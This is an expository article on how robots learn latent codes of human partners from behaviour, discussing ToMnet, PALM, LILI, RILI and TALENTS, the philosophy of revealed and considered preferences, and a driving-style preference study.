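# Predictive latent codes and human preferences in human-robot interaction

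## Background on robots that learn a summary of their partner

Human-robot interaction is the design and study of robots that work with or near people. These robots include factory arms that assemble parts beside a worker, wheelchair-mounted arms that help someone scratch an itch, and cars that share a road with human drivers. In each case, the robot's best action depends on what the person will do next, which varies from person to person. For example, some people lean towards a robot arm while others wait for it to reach them.

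A robot can adapt to differences between partners by keeping a short list of numbers for each one. It computes the numbers from what it has seen that person do and uses them to choose its own movements. During training, a neural network learns to compute numbers that help it predict something, often the person's next action. Engineers do not decide beforehand what each number means. It is an open question whether the numbers describe what the person wants, or a mixture of wants with skill, habit, fatigue and attention.

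### What a robot gains from a compact summary

In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) had participants work beside a robot arm that had to build the same tower of blocks as they did. The robot needs a good guess at which block the person will choose, and some idea of how that choice will shift as the person reacts to the robot. Most of the detail in a forecast of every hand motion would be wasted. In *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020) make the same point about people, who drive and walk among one another without modelling every small action that others take.

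A compact summary also saves time with a new partner. A robot cannot spend weeks learning from scratch how to help one patient, but it can practise beforehand with many different partners, usually simulated ones, and learn a suitable response to each kind. It then only has to work out where a real person falls among those kinds. In *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) look for a summary of "what differs across humans in a way that affects the robot's policy". Such a summary can leave out differences between people that never change what the robot should do.

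The idea is much older than these neural networks. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) defines a model of another agent as a function that takes part of the interaction history as input and predicts some property of interest, such as the other agent's future actions, class of behaviour ("aggressive" or "defensive"), or goals. A robot can plan around predicted actions, or use a predicted class to look up a strategy that works well against it. One of the paper's earliest examples is fictitious play, a game theory method from 1951 in which each player models the other by counting how often the other has made each move.

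There is recent evidence that learned summaries help real people, at least in a game. *TALENTS*, the system in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), learns summaries of artificial players of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and sorts them into types. During play it checks which type best predicts what its current partner is doing and responds to that type. In an online study, 119 people each played three four-minute rounds, with a different artificial partner each round. Teams with *TALENTS* scored significantly higher than teams with either comparison agent, although *TALENTS* had never trained on human play. Participants also rated what the agents were like to work with, in terms of workload, trust, fluency, coordination and satisfaction, but those ratings don't measure whether the summary *TALENTS* formed of a participant was accurate.

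Researchers still use this approach, and it still draws criticism. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), a study of repeated lane changes involving an autonomous car and a human driver, criticizes most such methods for assuming that the way people adapt to a robot does not change.

### Policy, reward function, latent code

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a robot or a character in a game. Its policy, written π(a | s), is the rule that gives the probability that it takes action a in situation s. Someone who knew a person's whole policy could predict that person's behaviour, as far as chance allows, without knowing the reasons for it.

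A reward function is a numerical score for states and actions, R(s, a), that serves as a model of what an agent wants. A perfectly rational agent would choose the policy with the highest expected total score, usually with later scores counting for less. It would maximise the expected value of

Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ),

where t counts time steps and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks the weight of rewards that lie further off. Real agents can fall short of this for all sorts of reasons. Even two agents that score every outcome alike will behave differently if one of them cannot see half the room.

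A latent code is the short vector, written z, that a robot computes from a partner's past behaviour and uses to choose its own actions. "Latent" means hidden: no sensor measures z. Two networks produce and test it. The encoder turns observed behaviour into the code, and the decoder turns the code into a prediction. If τ stands for the record of what the partner has done so far, the arrangement for predicting actions is

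- z = encoder(τ)
- predicted probabilities of the partner's next action = decoder(z, s)
- the robot's own action, drawn from its policy π_R(a_R | s, z).

Training compares the decoder's prediction with what the partner did and adjusts both networks to reduce the error. The designer does not supply labels such as "prefers the red block" or "has a stiff shoulder". The decoder in He and colleagues' PALM predicts the person's next movement, whereas the decoders in Xie and colleagues' LILI and Parekh and Losey's RILI predict what the robot itself will experience.

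### Machine Theory of Mind

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) is an early and clear example of the encoder-and-decoder idea. Psychologists use "theory of mind" to mean the human ability to represent other people's desires, beliefs and intentions. Rabinowitz and colleagues designed a network, the ToMnet, to learn to model other agents from behaviour alone, without a hand-written theory of how agents decide.

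The ToMnet has three parts. A character net processes a few past episodes of one agent's behaviour, turns each into a vector and adds the vectors to produce the character embedding. This embedding is the precursor of the latent code, but the ToMnet only observes and does not choose actions itself. A mental state net processes what the agent has done so far in the current episode. A prediction net combines both results with the present situation and outputs probabilities for the agent's next action. In most of the experiments, it also predicts which object the agent will take and where it will spend its time. Because training covers a large population of agents, the network's fixed weights come to represent what the agents have in common, while the embedding represents how one agent differs from the others.

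All the agents were computer programs moving around gridworlds, mazes of 11 by 11 squares with a few walls and four coloured objects. At each step an agent could move up, down, left or right, or stay put.

The simplest agents had no goals. Each had a fixed set of probabilities for the five moves, so one might nearly always go left and another nearly always up. The ToMnet, given an embedding of two numbers, arranged these agents by the move they had made most often. An embedding can therefore sort agents even when none of them has a goal.

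Rabinowitz and colleagues next built agents with reward functions. Each agent's reward function put nearly all its weight on one of the four objects and included a small penalty for every step, and the agent planned its route optimally. The two-number embedding grouped the agents by favourite object, even when the network had to predict only the next action, and although the ToMnet's design does not require it to infer a reward function. This is the most encouraging evidence that a code that predicts actions may also capture preferences, but it comes from agents that saw the whole maze, planned without error and differed only in their preferences.

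In a variation on the experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues raised the step penalty for a fifth of the agents until two steps cancelled out the largest possible reward for an object. These agents generally took whatever was closest. Given an episode in which an agent made a long detour to the orange object, the ToMnet predicted that the agent would go for orange again from anywhere in a new maze. Given an episode in which an agent took the nearest object, which happened to be green, it mostly predicted that the agent would take something nearby next time, whatever the colour. This is sensible, because a long walk to an object is good evidence that the agent likes it. A short walk is weak evidence, because an agent that dislikes walking would have made the same choice.

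The agents in the third population were neural networks trained by trial and error, and they differed in what they could perceive and remember. "Blind" agents saw nothing of the maze and knew only their last action and reward. Others saw a window of five by five squares but had no memory, and a third group had both. The ToMnet trained on 120 of these agents and was tested on 120 new ones. Here it needed a larger embedding of eight numbers, and Rabinowitz and colleagues at first found it hard to see any structure in it. They could see it after adding a bottleneck, a penalty on the amount of information the embedding carries. Two of the eight numbers then separated the kinds of agent, two separated the favourite objects, and the other four carried no information. The embedding also split the agents without memory into two groups that the researchers had not known about, one that followed walls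 clockwise and one that followed them anticlockwise.

For the blind agents, the part of the embedding that encoded the favourite object stayed at its default value. Training had rewarded each of these agents for reaching a favourite object, but they could not see the objects to steer towards it, so their behaviour did not reveal which one it was. A further experiment varied the width of the visual window and also trained the ToMnet to predict what agents would report about the locations of objects. The embedding then separated agents by field of view as well as by favourite object, though it barely distinguished the two widest windows, which led to much the same behaviour.

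Rabinowitz and colleagues also checked that the predictions depended on the embedding. They measured the error in predicting a new agent's next action as the average negative logarithm of the probability the network had given to the true action. The full network's error was 0.73, against 1.12 for a network with neither a character net nor a mental state net. When they shuffled the character embeddings, so that the full network used one agent's embedding to predict another's actions, the error rose to 1.69, which was worse than having no summary.

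The embedding separated action tendencies, favourite objects, kinds of agent and fields of view. It is harder to judge how much of this carries over to people. The researchers had built every agent and could colour each point in the embedding by its true reward function, which nobody can do for a person. They had also balanced the population. For the neural-network agents, they swapped the objects in each trained agent's input to produce four versions that differed only in favourite object. Preference and ability therefore varied independently, which probably made them easier to distinguish. In people the two may well be correlated. The paper leaves richer environments, comparison with human judgements, and agents that act on such a model to later work.

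### The mugs in the cupboard

The later papers tend to describe their codes in terms of the partner's aims. *TALENTS* predicts several actions ahead to learn "a representation of the agent's long-term intent". Xie and colleagues write of "hidden intentions", and He and colleagues write of the preferences and strategies of the simulated humans used in training.

A robot records which mug a person takes from a kitchen cupboard. Over ten visits, the person takes the mug on the low shelf eight times and the mug on the high shelf twice. They may like the low mug better. They may have trouble reaching the high shelf, and would be glad of the other mug if someone handed it to them. They may take the low mug out of routine, or they may have been tired on most of those visits. Or they may have noticed the high mug only on the two visits when they took it.

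Some of these people resemble agents in the gridworlds. Someone who takes the low mug to avoid stretching is like the agents with a high penalty for each step, which took whatever was closest. Someone who has not noticed the high mug is a little like a blind agent, because their behaviour has had no chance to show what they like.

Now suppose the robot can fetch either mug. It needs to know which explanation holds. If the person likes the low mug, the robot should bring that one. If the person has trouble reaching the high mug, it may be more helpful to bring the high one, even though the record at first seems to favor the low one. If the person overlooked the high mug, it might be best to point it out, and if they were tired, the answer may depend on the time of day. A robot that only has to keep out of the way has a much easier task, because it only needs to predict where the person's arm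 will go. As long as the cupboard and the person don't change, it may be enough to know that the arm usually goes to the low shelf.

Designers have often decided in advance what a robot's model of a person represents. *PARAssist* (2026), a framework for personalised robotic assistance, describes two earlier systems that did this. A dressing robot modelled a user's movement limits while the user moved a restricted arm at random. Another robot watched people do their share of a joint task, such as making pizza, and treated their behaviour as evidence of their preferences, including how many items they liked to have in the shared space. The random arm movements are fair evidence of what the arm can do, because they serve no purpose of the user's. The pizza-maker's behaviour is more ambiguous, because a person might keep few items in the shared space either because they like it clear or because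 reaching across it is hard.

The robot's job can also affect what its summary contains. Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, trained Overcooked agents for team reward alone, without asking them to predict anything about their partners. The simulated partners differed in how fast they worked at two kitchen tasks. When an agent could decide which task its partner did, its internal memory came to carry information about the partner's speeds, which reflect skill, not wants. Agents that couldn't make this decision carried much less of that information. The fetching robot and the robot that keeps out of the way differ in the same respect, since only the fetching robot's decision depends on the reason for the 8 in 10. But if their designers train both codes purely to predict which mug the person will take,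 the two robots may well end up with the same code.

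## What a code trained to predict actions keeps and discards

When a network learns a latent code by predicting actions, the code keeps information that lowers the prediction error and tends to lose the rest. The code therefore reflects what a person wants only to the extent that it affects what they do. PALM, an assistive system built by He and colleagues, is a useful case because the researchers set every simulated partner's goals and limits.

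### From four time steps to four numbers

The main experiments use two tasks. In Assistive Reacher, a robot arm on a flat plane has to move a simulated person, represented as a point, to a target that only the person knows. Once the robot makes contact, the person pushes at a right angle to the direction of the target, and the robot has to compensate. Some people push up to three times as hard as others. In Assistive Itch Scratching, a wheelchair-mounted robot arm helps someone who can move only their right arm and upper chest. The robot has to infer from the person's movements where on their arm the itch is.

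At each time step, PALM works as follows:

1. It takes the robot's observations, the person's actions and the robot's own actions from a window of four time steps. An "action" of the person is a change in the position of their body, which a tracking system could measure from outside.
2. A recurrent network, which reads the steps in order and carries a running summary from one to the next, turns this record into a code of four numbers.
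3. A small decoder predicts the person's next action from those four numbers.
4. The robot's policy takes the code and the current observation and outputs the robot's movement.

The encoder and decoder learn by minimising

‖decoder(z) − a_H‖² + c_KL · KL,

where a_H is the action the person actually took. The squared distance is the prediction error. The KL penalty comes from a kind of network called a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each number in the code, and the code is a random draw from that bell curve. The penalty measures how far the curve lies from a standard one with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For each number it equals

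½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²),

which is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1. A number that has those values for every partner is pure noise. The constant c_KL therefore sets a price on information, and the code gains by holding a fact about the partner only if the fact improves the prediction by more than it costs.

PALM's decoder receives only the code as input. Many similar systems also give the decoder the current situation, but in PALM, anything about the situation that affects the next movement, such as the arm's current position, has to pass through the code's four numbers. Some of the code may therefore describe the situation rather than the person. The window is also only four time steps, or about a quarter of a second, based on He and colleagues' figure of 150 seconds for 2,500 steps. Fatigue that builds up over an hour can affect the code only by changing movement within that window.

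### What the robot's own training adds

PALM's code reflects more than prediction, because He and colleagues train the encoder, the decoder and the robot's policy together on a sum of three losses: the prediction loss above, a reinforcement learning loss that reflects the robot's reward, and an imitation loss that penalises the robot for departing from an expert robot's movements. They weight the imitation loss ten times as heavily as each of the others. In the itch task, the expert is a policy they had already trained alongside the simulated person, with the itch position as an input. Imitating this expert pushes the code to represent the itch position, as far as the history reveals it, whether or not the position helps to predict movements. With a real person, the itch position is not known in advance, so no such expert is available.

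With a new partner, the robot has no reward or expert, but it can still observe actions. PALM collects 2,500 time steps of interaction, then makes one to five small adjustments to its networks to lower the prediction loss. The stated aim is for the code to match the person's true hidden information, which can't be observed directly, so the paper treats prediction as a proxy.

The table gives rewards as fractions of an oracle's reward. "Familiar" partners have targets in three quarters of the circle, or itches on three of the arm's four portions, and "unfamiliar" partners have theirs in the remaining quarter or portion. He and colleagues simulated all the partners.

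| Task | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar, after adaptation | Unfamiliar, no prediction loss | Unfamiliar, encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistive Reacher | 0.72 ± 0.02 | 0.38 ± 0.10 | 0.43 ± 0.13 | 0.30 ± 0.05 | 0.24 ± 0.05 |
| Itch along a line | 0.75 ± 0.01 | 0.48 ± 0.08 | 0.51 ± 0.08 | 0.50 ± 0.08 | 0.21 ± 0.06 |
| Itch anywhere on the arm | 0.58 ± 0.03 | 0.49 ± 0.02 | 0.50 ± 0.02 | 0.45 ± 0.02 | 0.15 ± 0.07 |
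| Itch anywhere, effort also varies | 0.34 ± 0.02 | 0.26 ± 0.01 | 0.29 ± 0.02 | 0.25 ± 0.01 | 0.11 ± 0.05 |

The margins for unfamiliar partners are standard deviations over three training runs, so small differences mean little. Adaptation helps slightly in every row, but in most rows the gain is smaller than the margin.

The most relevant column is the one without the prediction loss, where only the robot's reward and the expert's movements shape the code. In the first and last itch sets, the robot does about as well with this version as with full PALM, so a good reward is weak evidence about what action prediction in particular put into the code. For the frozen-encoder version, He and colleagues trained the encoder in advance on the expert's interactions and then held it fixed while the robot learned. This version has the lowest score in every row. Part of the reason may be that a robot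 that is still learning gets into situations that an expert never does, but the result suggests that joint training contributes a lot to PALM's success.

He and colleagues also tested a bed-bathing task, in which the robot must find and clean a patch of skin on the forearm. PALM's lead was smaller on this task. They suspect that a robot can do well just by staying in contact with the forearm if the simulated person has learned to turn the arm to help. A robot using this strategy needs to know very little about what its partner wants.

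### Predicting the robot's reward instead

LILI and RILI train their codes on different targets. In LILI, Xie and colleagues compute a code of eight numbers from the robot's states, actions and rewards during one interaction, and the robot uses it throughout the next. The decoder takes the code and the robot's current state and action, and predicts the robot's next state and reward. RILI (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) drops the states from the target. Its encoder computes ten numbers from the previous four interactions, and its decoder uses these numbers and the robot's trajectory to reconstruct only the robot's rewards. In the longer version of this work, Parekh and Losey use one code for what the partner is doing now and another for the rule by which the partner changes from one interaction to the next.

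A code that predicts reward is not necessarily closer to a preference than one that predicts movement, because the reward in these systems is the robot's score. When LILI plays air hockey, the robot scores by blocking the puck, so the code has to capture where the opponent will aim. The opponent's reasons are irrelevant unless they affect the next shot. Against another robot, LILI blocked 91% of the last 100 shots. Xie and colleagues found the full version too brittle for human opponents, so they tested a variant that does not try to influence its opponent. Against one expert player, this variant blocked 29 of 40 shots, compared with 18 of 40 for a robot without a code. The player followed the same rule as the robot opponent, aiming away from the previous block.

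RILI has been tested with people in a larger study, which has a similar limitation. In the study by Parekh and colleagues, 18 participants each built 35 towers from blocks that the robot had pushed towards them, and the robot earned reward when the tower matched its target. The researchers worried that everyone would build from the bottom up, so they told a third of the participants to build from the top down, a third from the middle out and a third from the ends in. RILI earned more reward than an earlier method over the last five towers. Its code had to reflect how each person responded to the position of the blocks, but that response came largely from an instruction and didn't have to depend on whether the person preferred one tower to another.

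In PALM's tasks the person and the robot share one reward function, so a code that predicted the reward would have to capture something the person wants. But He and colleagues point out that LILI and RILI need to observe rewards when they meet a new partner. This is a problem because a robot would already need to know where a person's arm itched to calculate the reward for scratching it.

### What "sufficient information" covers

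He and colleagues argue for predicting actions from the intuition that if a network can predict a person's next action, it has extracted "the sufficient information about the human's policy". In statistics, a summary of data is sufficient for a quantity if the rest of the data adds nothing about that quantity once the summary is known. A code can be sufficient for the next action without being sufficient for the policy.

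In Assistive Reacher, He and colleagues trained PALM on partners with targets all around the circle and plotted the codes, coloured by target direction. With a suitable KL penalty, the codes formed a ring with neighbouring directions next to each other, although PALM never received the direction as a label. LILI and RILI did not recover the ring when trained on a limited set of partners, perhaps because many different partners can lead to the same low reward. He and colleagues expect even an ideal ring to have a small blob inside it, made up of codes from the time steps before the robot touches the person, when all partners behave alike. A person with a target to the north and one with a target to the south already have different policies, because they will respond to contact in opposite ways, but that difference can't help predict what they do before contact.

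The squared error also limits what PALM can learn about a policy. A decoder minimises this error by predicting the average action, E[a_H | z], whereas a policy gives the probability of every action. If two people make the same movement on average, but one has a tremor and the other a steady hand, the best prediction is the same for both. The prediction loss therefore doesn't train the encoder to distinguish them, and the code can lose information about how reliably a person acts, which is part of skill. If someone reaches left half the time and right half the time, the best prediction is a hand in the middle, where it never goes. Decoders that output probabilities for a list of possible actions, as the ToMnet's did, avoid this particular problem.

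A policy also covers situations that never come up in training. The robot's behaviour helps determine which situations do come up, so it also affects what the code can contain. In Assistive Reacher, a robot that kept its distance and never touched its partner would soon predict that partner very well.

### More than a preference

Even a code that captured a person's whole policy would contain more than their preferences. In Assistive Reacher, the person's push depends on the target direction, α, which reflects where they want to go, and on a strength, k, which is closer to a fact about their body. Perfect prediction requires both, because two people with the same target but different strengths push differently. The coloured plot shows that the code kept the direction, but it can't show whether the code also kept the strength.

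In the hardest itch-scratching set, both the itch position and a penalty on effort vary, with the penalty taking one of three values. He and colleagues use the penalty to imitate different levels of mobility, but it is a term in the simulated person's reward function. Whether effort is part of a preference depends on how one defines preference. Partners with a larger penalty make smaller, steadier movements. With much larger penalties than those in the main experiments, they became more likely to hold the itchy spot out for the robot than to scratch it themselves. A network that predicts their movements must account for both the itch and the effort, but nothing in the loss requires it to store them in separate numbers.

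The partners in this set also vary by random seed. He and colleagues trained those at each effort level from two seeds, so learning started from different random values. Two partners with the same itch and the same penalty may therefore have learned to move differently, even though they want the same thing and have the same abilities. If so, the difference helps predict their actions, and the code should keep it. The robot's score with familiar partners drops from 0.58 to 0.34 when effort and seeds both vary, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

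A system for Overcooked provides much stronger evidence that such codes pick up skill. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) train a recurrent network to predict the next state of the game from its code and its own action. The next state also depends on the partner's action, so the code has to help predict that action too. The training partners are artificial players saved at early, middle and late stages of learning, so some are much better cooks than others. They all learned from the same team reward, but they also differ in their conventions. For instance, when holding an onion just below a pot, some tend to move left and others tend to move up to the pot.

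The resulting code predicted artificial partners' movements well above chance and reflected their level of skill. It could hardly have learned to represent differences in what partners want from the game, because its training partners all wanted the same thing. Yet the system did better than five others in games with 73 human participants, who also rated it the most adaptable. A system can evidently work well with people, and seem to adapt to them, without a code trained on differences in preference.

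A robot may even benefit from a code that holds more than what its partner wants. He et al. compared PALM with a method that receives the itch position and effort level as labels during training. That method arranged familiar partners sensibly but performed less well than PALM with unfamiliar ones. They suggest that hand-made labels don't convey how a person with a given itch will move, which is what the robot has to respond to.

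### Less than a preference

The code can also leave wants out, as it does with every partner's target before contact in Assistive Reacher. Written in terms of probabilities, a want W adds nothing to prediction if

P(next action | history, W) = P(next action | history).

When this holds throughout the training data, including W in the code costs something under the KL penalty and gains nothing.

The code can also discard preferences that never affect a person's actions. A person may prefer the robot to ask before touching them, or to scratch more gently, but hold their arm the same way whatever the robot does, perhaps because they have learned that it does not respond. This problem can't arise with simulated partners, which have no preferences beyond the reward function they were trained on. It may be worse for people who find movement hard, and the code could be least informative for those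 who need the most help, because small movements reveal less than large ones.

Even when what a person wants affects their actions, inferring it from those actions may require outside knowledge. The partner in Assistive Reacher pushes at a right angle to the target, and PALM can observe only the direction of the push. During training, the robot learns from rewards and from the expert which target goes with each push. This works because every partner follows the same rule. Suppose half the partners turned their push 90 degrees clockwise from the target and the other half 90 degrees anticlockwise. A push to the north could then mean a target to the east or to the west. The code could predict every push perfectly, and the robot still could not determine which way to take the person.

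### When speed outweighs the goal

A want can affect actions and still drop out of the code if something else affects them more. Suppose that partners differ in only two ways, their speed S and their goal G, which are independent of each other. Measure both on scales with mean 0 and variance 1, and suppose that the network has to predict a movement with two components,

a = (√5 · S, G).

Speed then accounts for a variance of 5 and the goal for a variance of 1, out of a total of 6. If the code has room for only one number, it might be any mixture z = S cos θ + G sin θ. The best linear prediction from z explains

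5 cos²θ + sin²θ

of the variance. This is largest when θ = 0, where the code is speed and nothing else.

| What the single number holds | Variance explained | Variance left over |
|---|---|---|
| Speed only | 5 (83%) | 1 (17%) |
| Equal mixture of speed and goal | 3 (50%) | 3 (50%) |
| Goal only | 1 (17%) | 5 (83%) |

The best one-number code predicts most of what partners do but contains no information about their goals. It would be the worst of the three codes for a robot that has to fetch the right object.

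A wider code does not always solve the problem, because the KL penalty can narrow it again. For a linear network and bell-shaped factors, the trade-off can be worked out exactly. Let λ be the variance that a factor adds to the action, and let σ² be the share of one code number that is noise. Storing the factor with that much noise leaves a prediction error of λσ² and costs −(c_KL / 2) ln σ² in penalty. The sum is smallest at σ² = c_KL / (2λ). If that comes to 1 or more, the cheapest option is to let the number be all noise, so a factor survives only if

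λ > c_KL / 2.

In the example, any c_KL from 2 up to 10 removes the goal and keeps the speed, even if the code has a hundred numbers. When the code has only one number, the penalty also prevents a flexible network from storing two values in that number's digits.

The same arithmetic helps to explain the ring. In Assistive Reacher, the strength of the push, k, ranges evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, so its variance is 1/12. If the push is treated as the action and the targets are spread evenly around the circle, the total variance of the push is 1 + 1/12. A code that holds only the direction of the target explains 1 of that total, or 92%, and adding the strength explains the other 8%. Strength alone explains none of it, because pushes of any given strength average to zero across all directions. PALM's clearest success at recovering something its partners wanted therefore came in a task where what they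 wanted accounted for most of the variation in their actions. If people's speed or stiffness varied far more than their goals, the same training could favour a code that keeps speed or stiffness and discards goals.

These shares also depend on how the designer measures an action. If the decoder had to predict only which object the hand ends up at, speed might not matter. Joint training can also change the balance, because rewarding the robot for reaching the right goal favors keeping the goal in the code even when the goal adds little to prediction.

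### Recent partner codes in games and on robots

Researchers still train codes on partners' actions, though recent examples with human partners come mostly from games. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* presents *TALENTS*, whose code needs to hold different information from PALM's. The *TALENTS* decoder receives the current observation along with the code, so the code is freer to describe the partner rather than the moment. Predicting several actions ahead should also favour features that change more slowly, such as the part of the kitchen where a partner tends to work, over the details of a single step.

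*TALENTS* then discards information a second time. Its policy receives only the partner's type, which raises or lowers the probability of each of the agent's own actions by a fixed amount. This adjustment is the same for any two partners of the same type, however much their codes differ. A preference that produces only small differences in behaviour could therefore be encoded and then lost at this step.

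Other recent work adapts to partners without training a code to predict them. *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo, 2026) trains an Overcooked agent to choose among several patterns of its own behaviour based on what its partner has been doing. The agent earns the team's reward, plus a bonus for making the patterns distinct. Its hidden variable describes the agent's response, so a partner's coordination style and skill affect the variable only when they call for different responses. The variable would not distinguish two partners who want different things but need the same help.

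Some designers of physical robots no longer use a separate partner code. In *Learning to Assist*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use vision-language-action models, which are large networks that turn camera images and a written command into robot movements. Their equations include the human's intent as a hidden variable, but the network learns directly from demonstrations and never has to compute that variable as a separate vector. "Intent" here means the help a person needs at that moment, such as being handed a screwdriver, and Xu and colleagues assume that the current observation reveals it. This assumption sometimes fails, for much the same reason as in PALM's blob. Just before a handover, someone who is still working looks very similar to someone who is about to reach out, and the robot sometimes offered the tool too early.

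## What counts as a preference, and as representing one

Suppose the person who usually takes the low mug is recovering from a shoulder injury, and takes it because stretching hurts. If the robot asked, they would say they like the high mug better. If they thought it over with their physiotherapist's advice in mind, they might decide to reach for the high mug themselves, because the exercise will help them recover. The robot should bring the low mug if it goes by what the person does, the high mug if it goes by what they say, and neither if it goes by what they would want on reflection.

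### Preferences inferred from choices

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences in terms of choices, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the simplest such rule. Option X is at least as good as option Y for a person if they choose X from some set of options that also contains Y. They strictly prefer X if they never choose Y when X is available, and are indifferent if they choose each when the other is available.

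Oddly, the person counts as indifferent between the mugs under this rule, because they sometimes took the low mug when the high one was there and sometimes did the reverse. The split of eight to two makes no difference. An economist could treat visits when the person is tired and visits when they are rested as different choices, but a robot that sees only a hand and a cupboard may not be able to tell these visits apart.

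The philosopher Daniel Hausman criticises this approach, known as revealed preference theory, in his book *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) and again in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023). He argues that a choice depends on the person's beliefs and available options as well as their preferences. In an example he takes from Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio. Tony would rather go to Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly believes it is closed, so he makes the same choice as Vincent despite having the opposite preference. Similarly, someone might take the low mug only because they haven't noticed the high one.

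Johanna Thoma, another philosopher, has defended revealed preference theory by including the chooser's beliefs in the description of the options. On her view, Vincent chose between two restaurants, while Tony chose from a set that, as far as he knew, did not include Pizza Vesuvio. Hausman replies that an observer then cannot tell from the men's behaviour what they were choosing between. This is a serious problem for a robot, which has little evidence besides behaviour. Thoma also points out that economists can often ignore the reasons behind a choice. A robot that only has to keep clear of someone's arm can ignore them too.

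People also have preferences between outcomes they never get to choose between, and their choices don't reveal these preferences. Hausman gives the example of voters, who have preferences about who wins an election although no single voter decides it. Similarly, a patient may want the robot to ask before touching them, but their choices can't reveal this if they never get to choose whether it asks.

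### Stated preferences and considered preferences

One way to fill this gap is to ask people what they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to understand their answers, either as more behaviour or as reports by people with privileged access to their own minds. A designer who wants to check a latent code against these answers needs something like the second interpretation, because otherwise each answer is only another action for the robot to predict.

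People's reports of their preferences can be unreliable, and some researchers think that people construct many of their preferences when asked, influenced by how the question is worded. A person who has never thought about their mugs may have no ranking until the robot asks for one. In that case, the ten earlier visits contain no ranking for a code to capture.

A considered preference is one that a person would endorse on reflection. The philosopher Richard Arneson defines "ideally considered" preferences as those someone would have after thinking thoroughly, in a calm mood, with all the relevant information and no errors of reasoning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there seems to be no easy way to find out what these are. A robot that left the high mug on the shelf to protect the patient's shoulder would be guessing at the patient's considered preferences and might be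 ignoring a direct request.

### Is avoiding effort a preference?

The person at the cupboard can have preferences about which mug they get, how far they have to stretch, and what the robot does near them. If they avoid the high shelf because reaching is tiring, does that count as a preference?

Hausman treats preferences as total evaluations, which rank options by everything the person considers relevant, so anything that influences a choice, apart from beliefs and constraints, does so through the ranking. On this view, someone who knows about the high mug and could reach it, but finds the stretch too tiring, prefers the low mug. Someone who cannot reach the high shelf at all faces a constraint, so their choice doesn't show which mug they prefer. When a reach is possible but painful, it is hard to tell whether to count the difficulty as effort or as a constraint.

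The tired person could still naturally say, "I prefer the high mug, but it's a nuisance to get." This is a partial preference, which ranks the mugs in one respect and leaves out the effort of fetching them.

The two descriptions are consistent if the options are specified in more detail. In an example that Hausman discusses, Thoma drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next morning because she wants to stay calm for an important meeting. She still likes coffee better than tea, but coffee before an important meeting is a different option from coffee on an ordinary day. Similarly, a high mug that the person has to reach for is a different option from a high mug that the robot hands them.

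Here are some made-up scores for two people. Each score is the mug's value to that person minus the effort of reaching for it.

| Option | Person who likes the low mug | Person who finds the high shelf tiring |
|---|---|---|
| Low mug, person reaches | 4 − 1 = 3 | 3 − 1 = 2 |
| High mug, person reaches | 3 − 1 = 2 | 5 − 4 = 1 |
| Low mug, robot reaches | 4 | 3 |
| High mug, robot reaches | 3 | 5 |

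When they reach for a mug themselves, both people prefer the low one by one point. When the robot reaches for them, the first person still prefers the low mug, but the second prefers the high one. Neither person's ranking of the four options has changed, but the robot has made two more of them available. Avoiding the high shelf is therefore a real preference about what to fetch for oneself, but it can be a poor guide to what someone else should fetch.

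The table assumes that neither person minds how the robot behaves. Suppose the second person dislikes the robot leaning over them to reach the high shelf, and this lowers the value of getting the high mug from the robot by three points, to 2. They would then rather have the low mug. If the robot came round the other side, the high mug might be the best option again.

Effort doesn't always count against an option. The patient who wants the exercise values the stretch, at least on reflection. A designer can also define a preference to include effort, as He and colleagues did for PALM's simulated partners.

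### Drivers who become passengers

A self-driving car also takes over work that a person used to do. Basu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?*, tested whether people want such a car to drive the way they do. They invited 15 students to a simulator for two sessions. In the first, each student drove with a steering wheel and pedals for 15 to 20 minutes along a 9.6-mile track shown on a projection screen.

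In the second session, the participants rode as passengers through four driving tasks from the track, each in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive style and a defensive one. They did not know that one of the styles was theirs. In pilot runs, some people had recognised their own driving by the jitter that the simulator's touchy steering and sluggish brakes produced, so the researchers adjusted the controls, smoothed the recordings, and changed the scenery and the order of the tasks.

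Participants rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, preference for everyday use and similarity to their own driving. Basu and colleagues also gave each style a defensiveness score for each task, based on measurements such as the distance to the car in front and the speed through a turn.

Overall, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). Nine of the 15 preferred a different style from their own on at least one task. The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks, a lane change around a slow car while another car approached quickly in the next lane, and a left turn at a traffic light. On a different lane-change task, participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. Several had left more room than even the defensive car did. One participant, who didn't know the driving was their own, said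 it left "a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

Depending on the task, 46% to 67% of participants likewise failed to identify their own style. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of only 0.40 with the defensiveness of their actual style, but 0.86 with that of the style they preferred. Between 80% and 93% of participants, depending on the task, preferred the style they thought was closest to their own. Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive.

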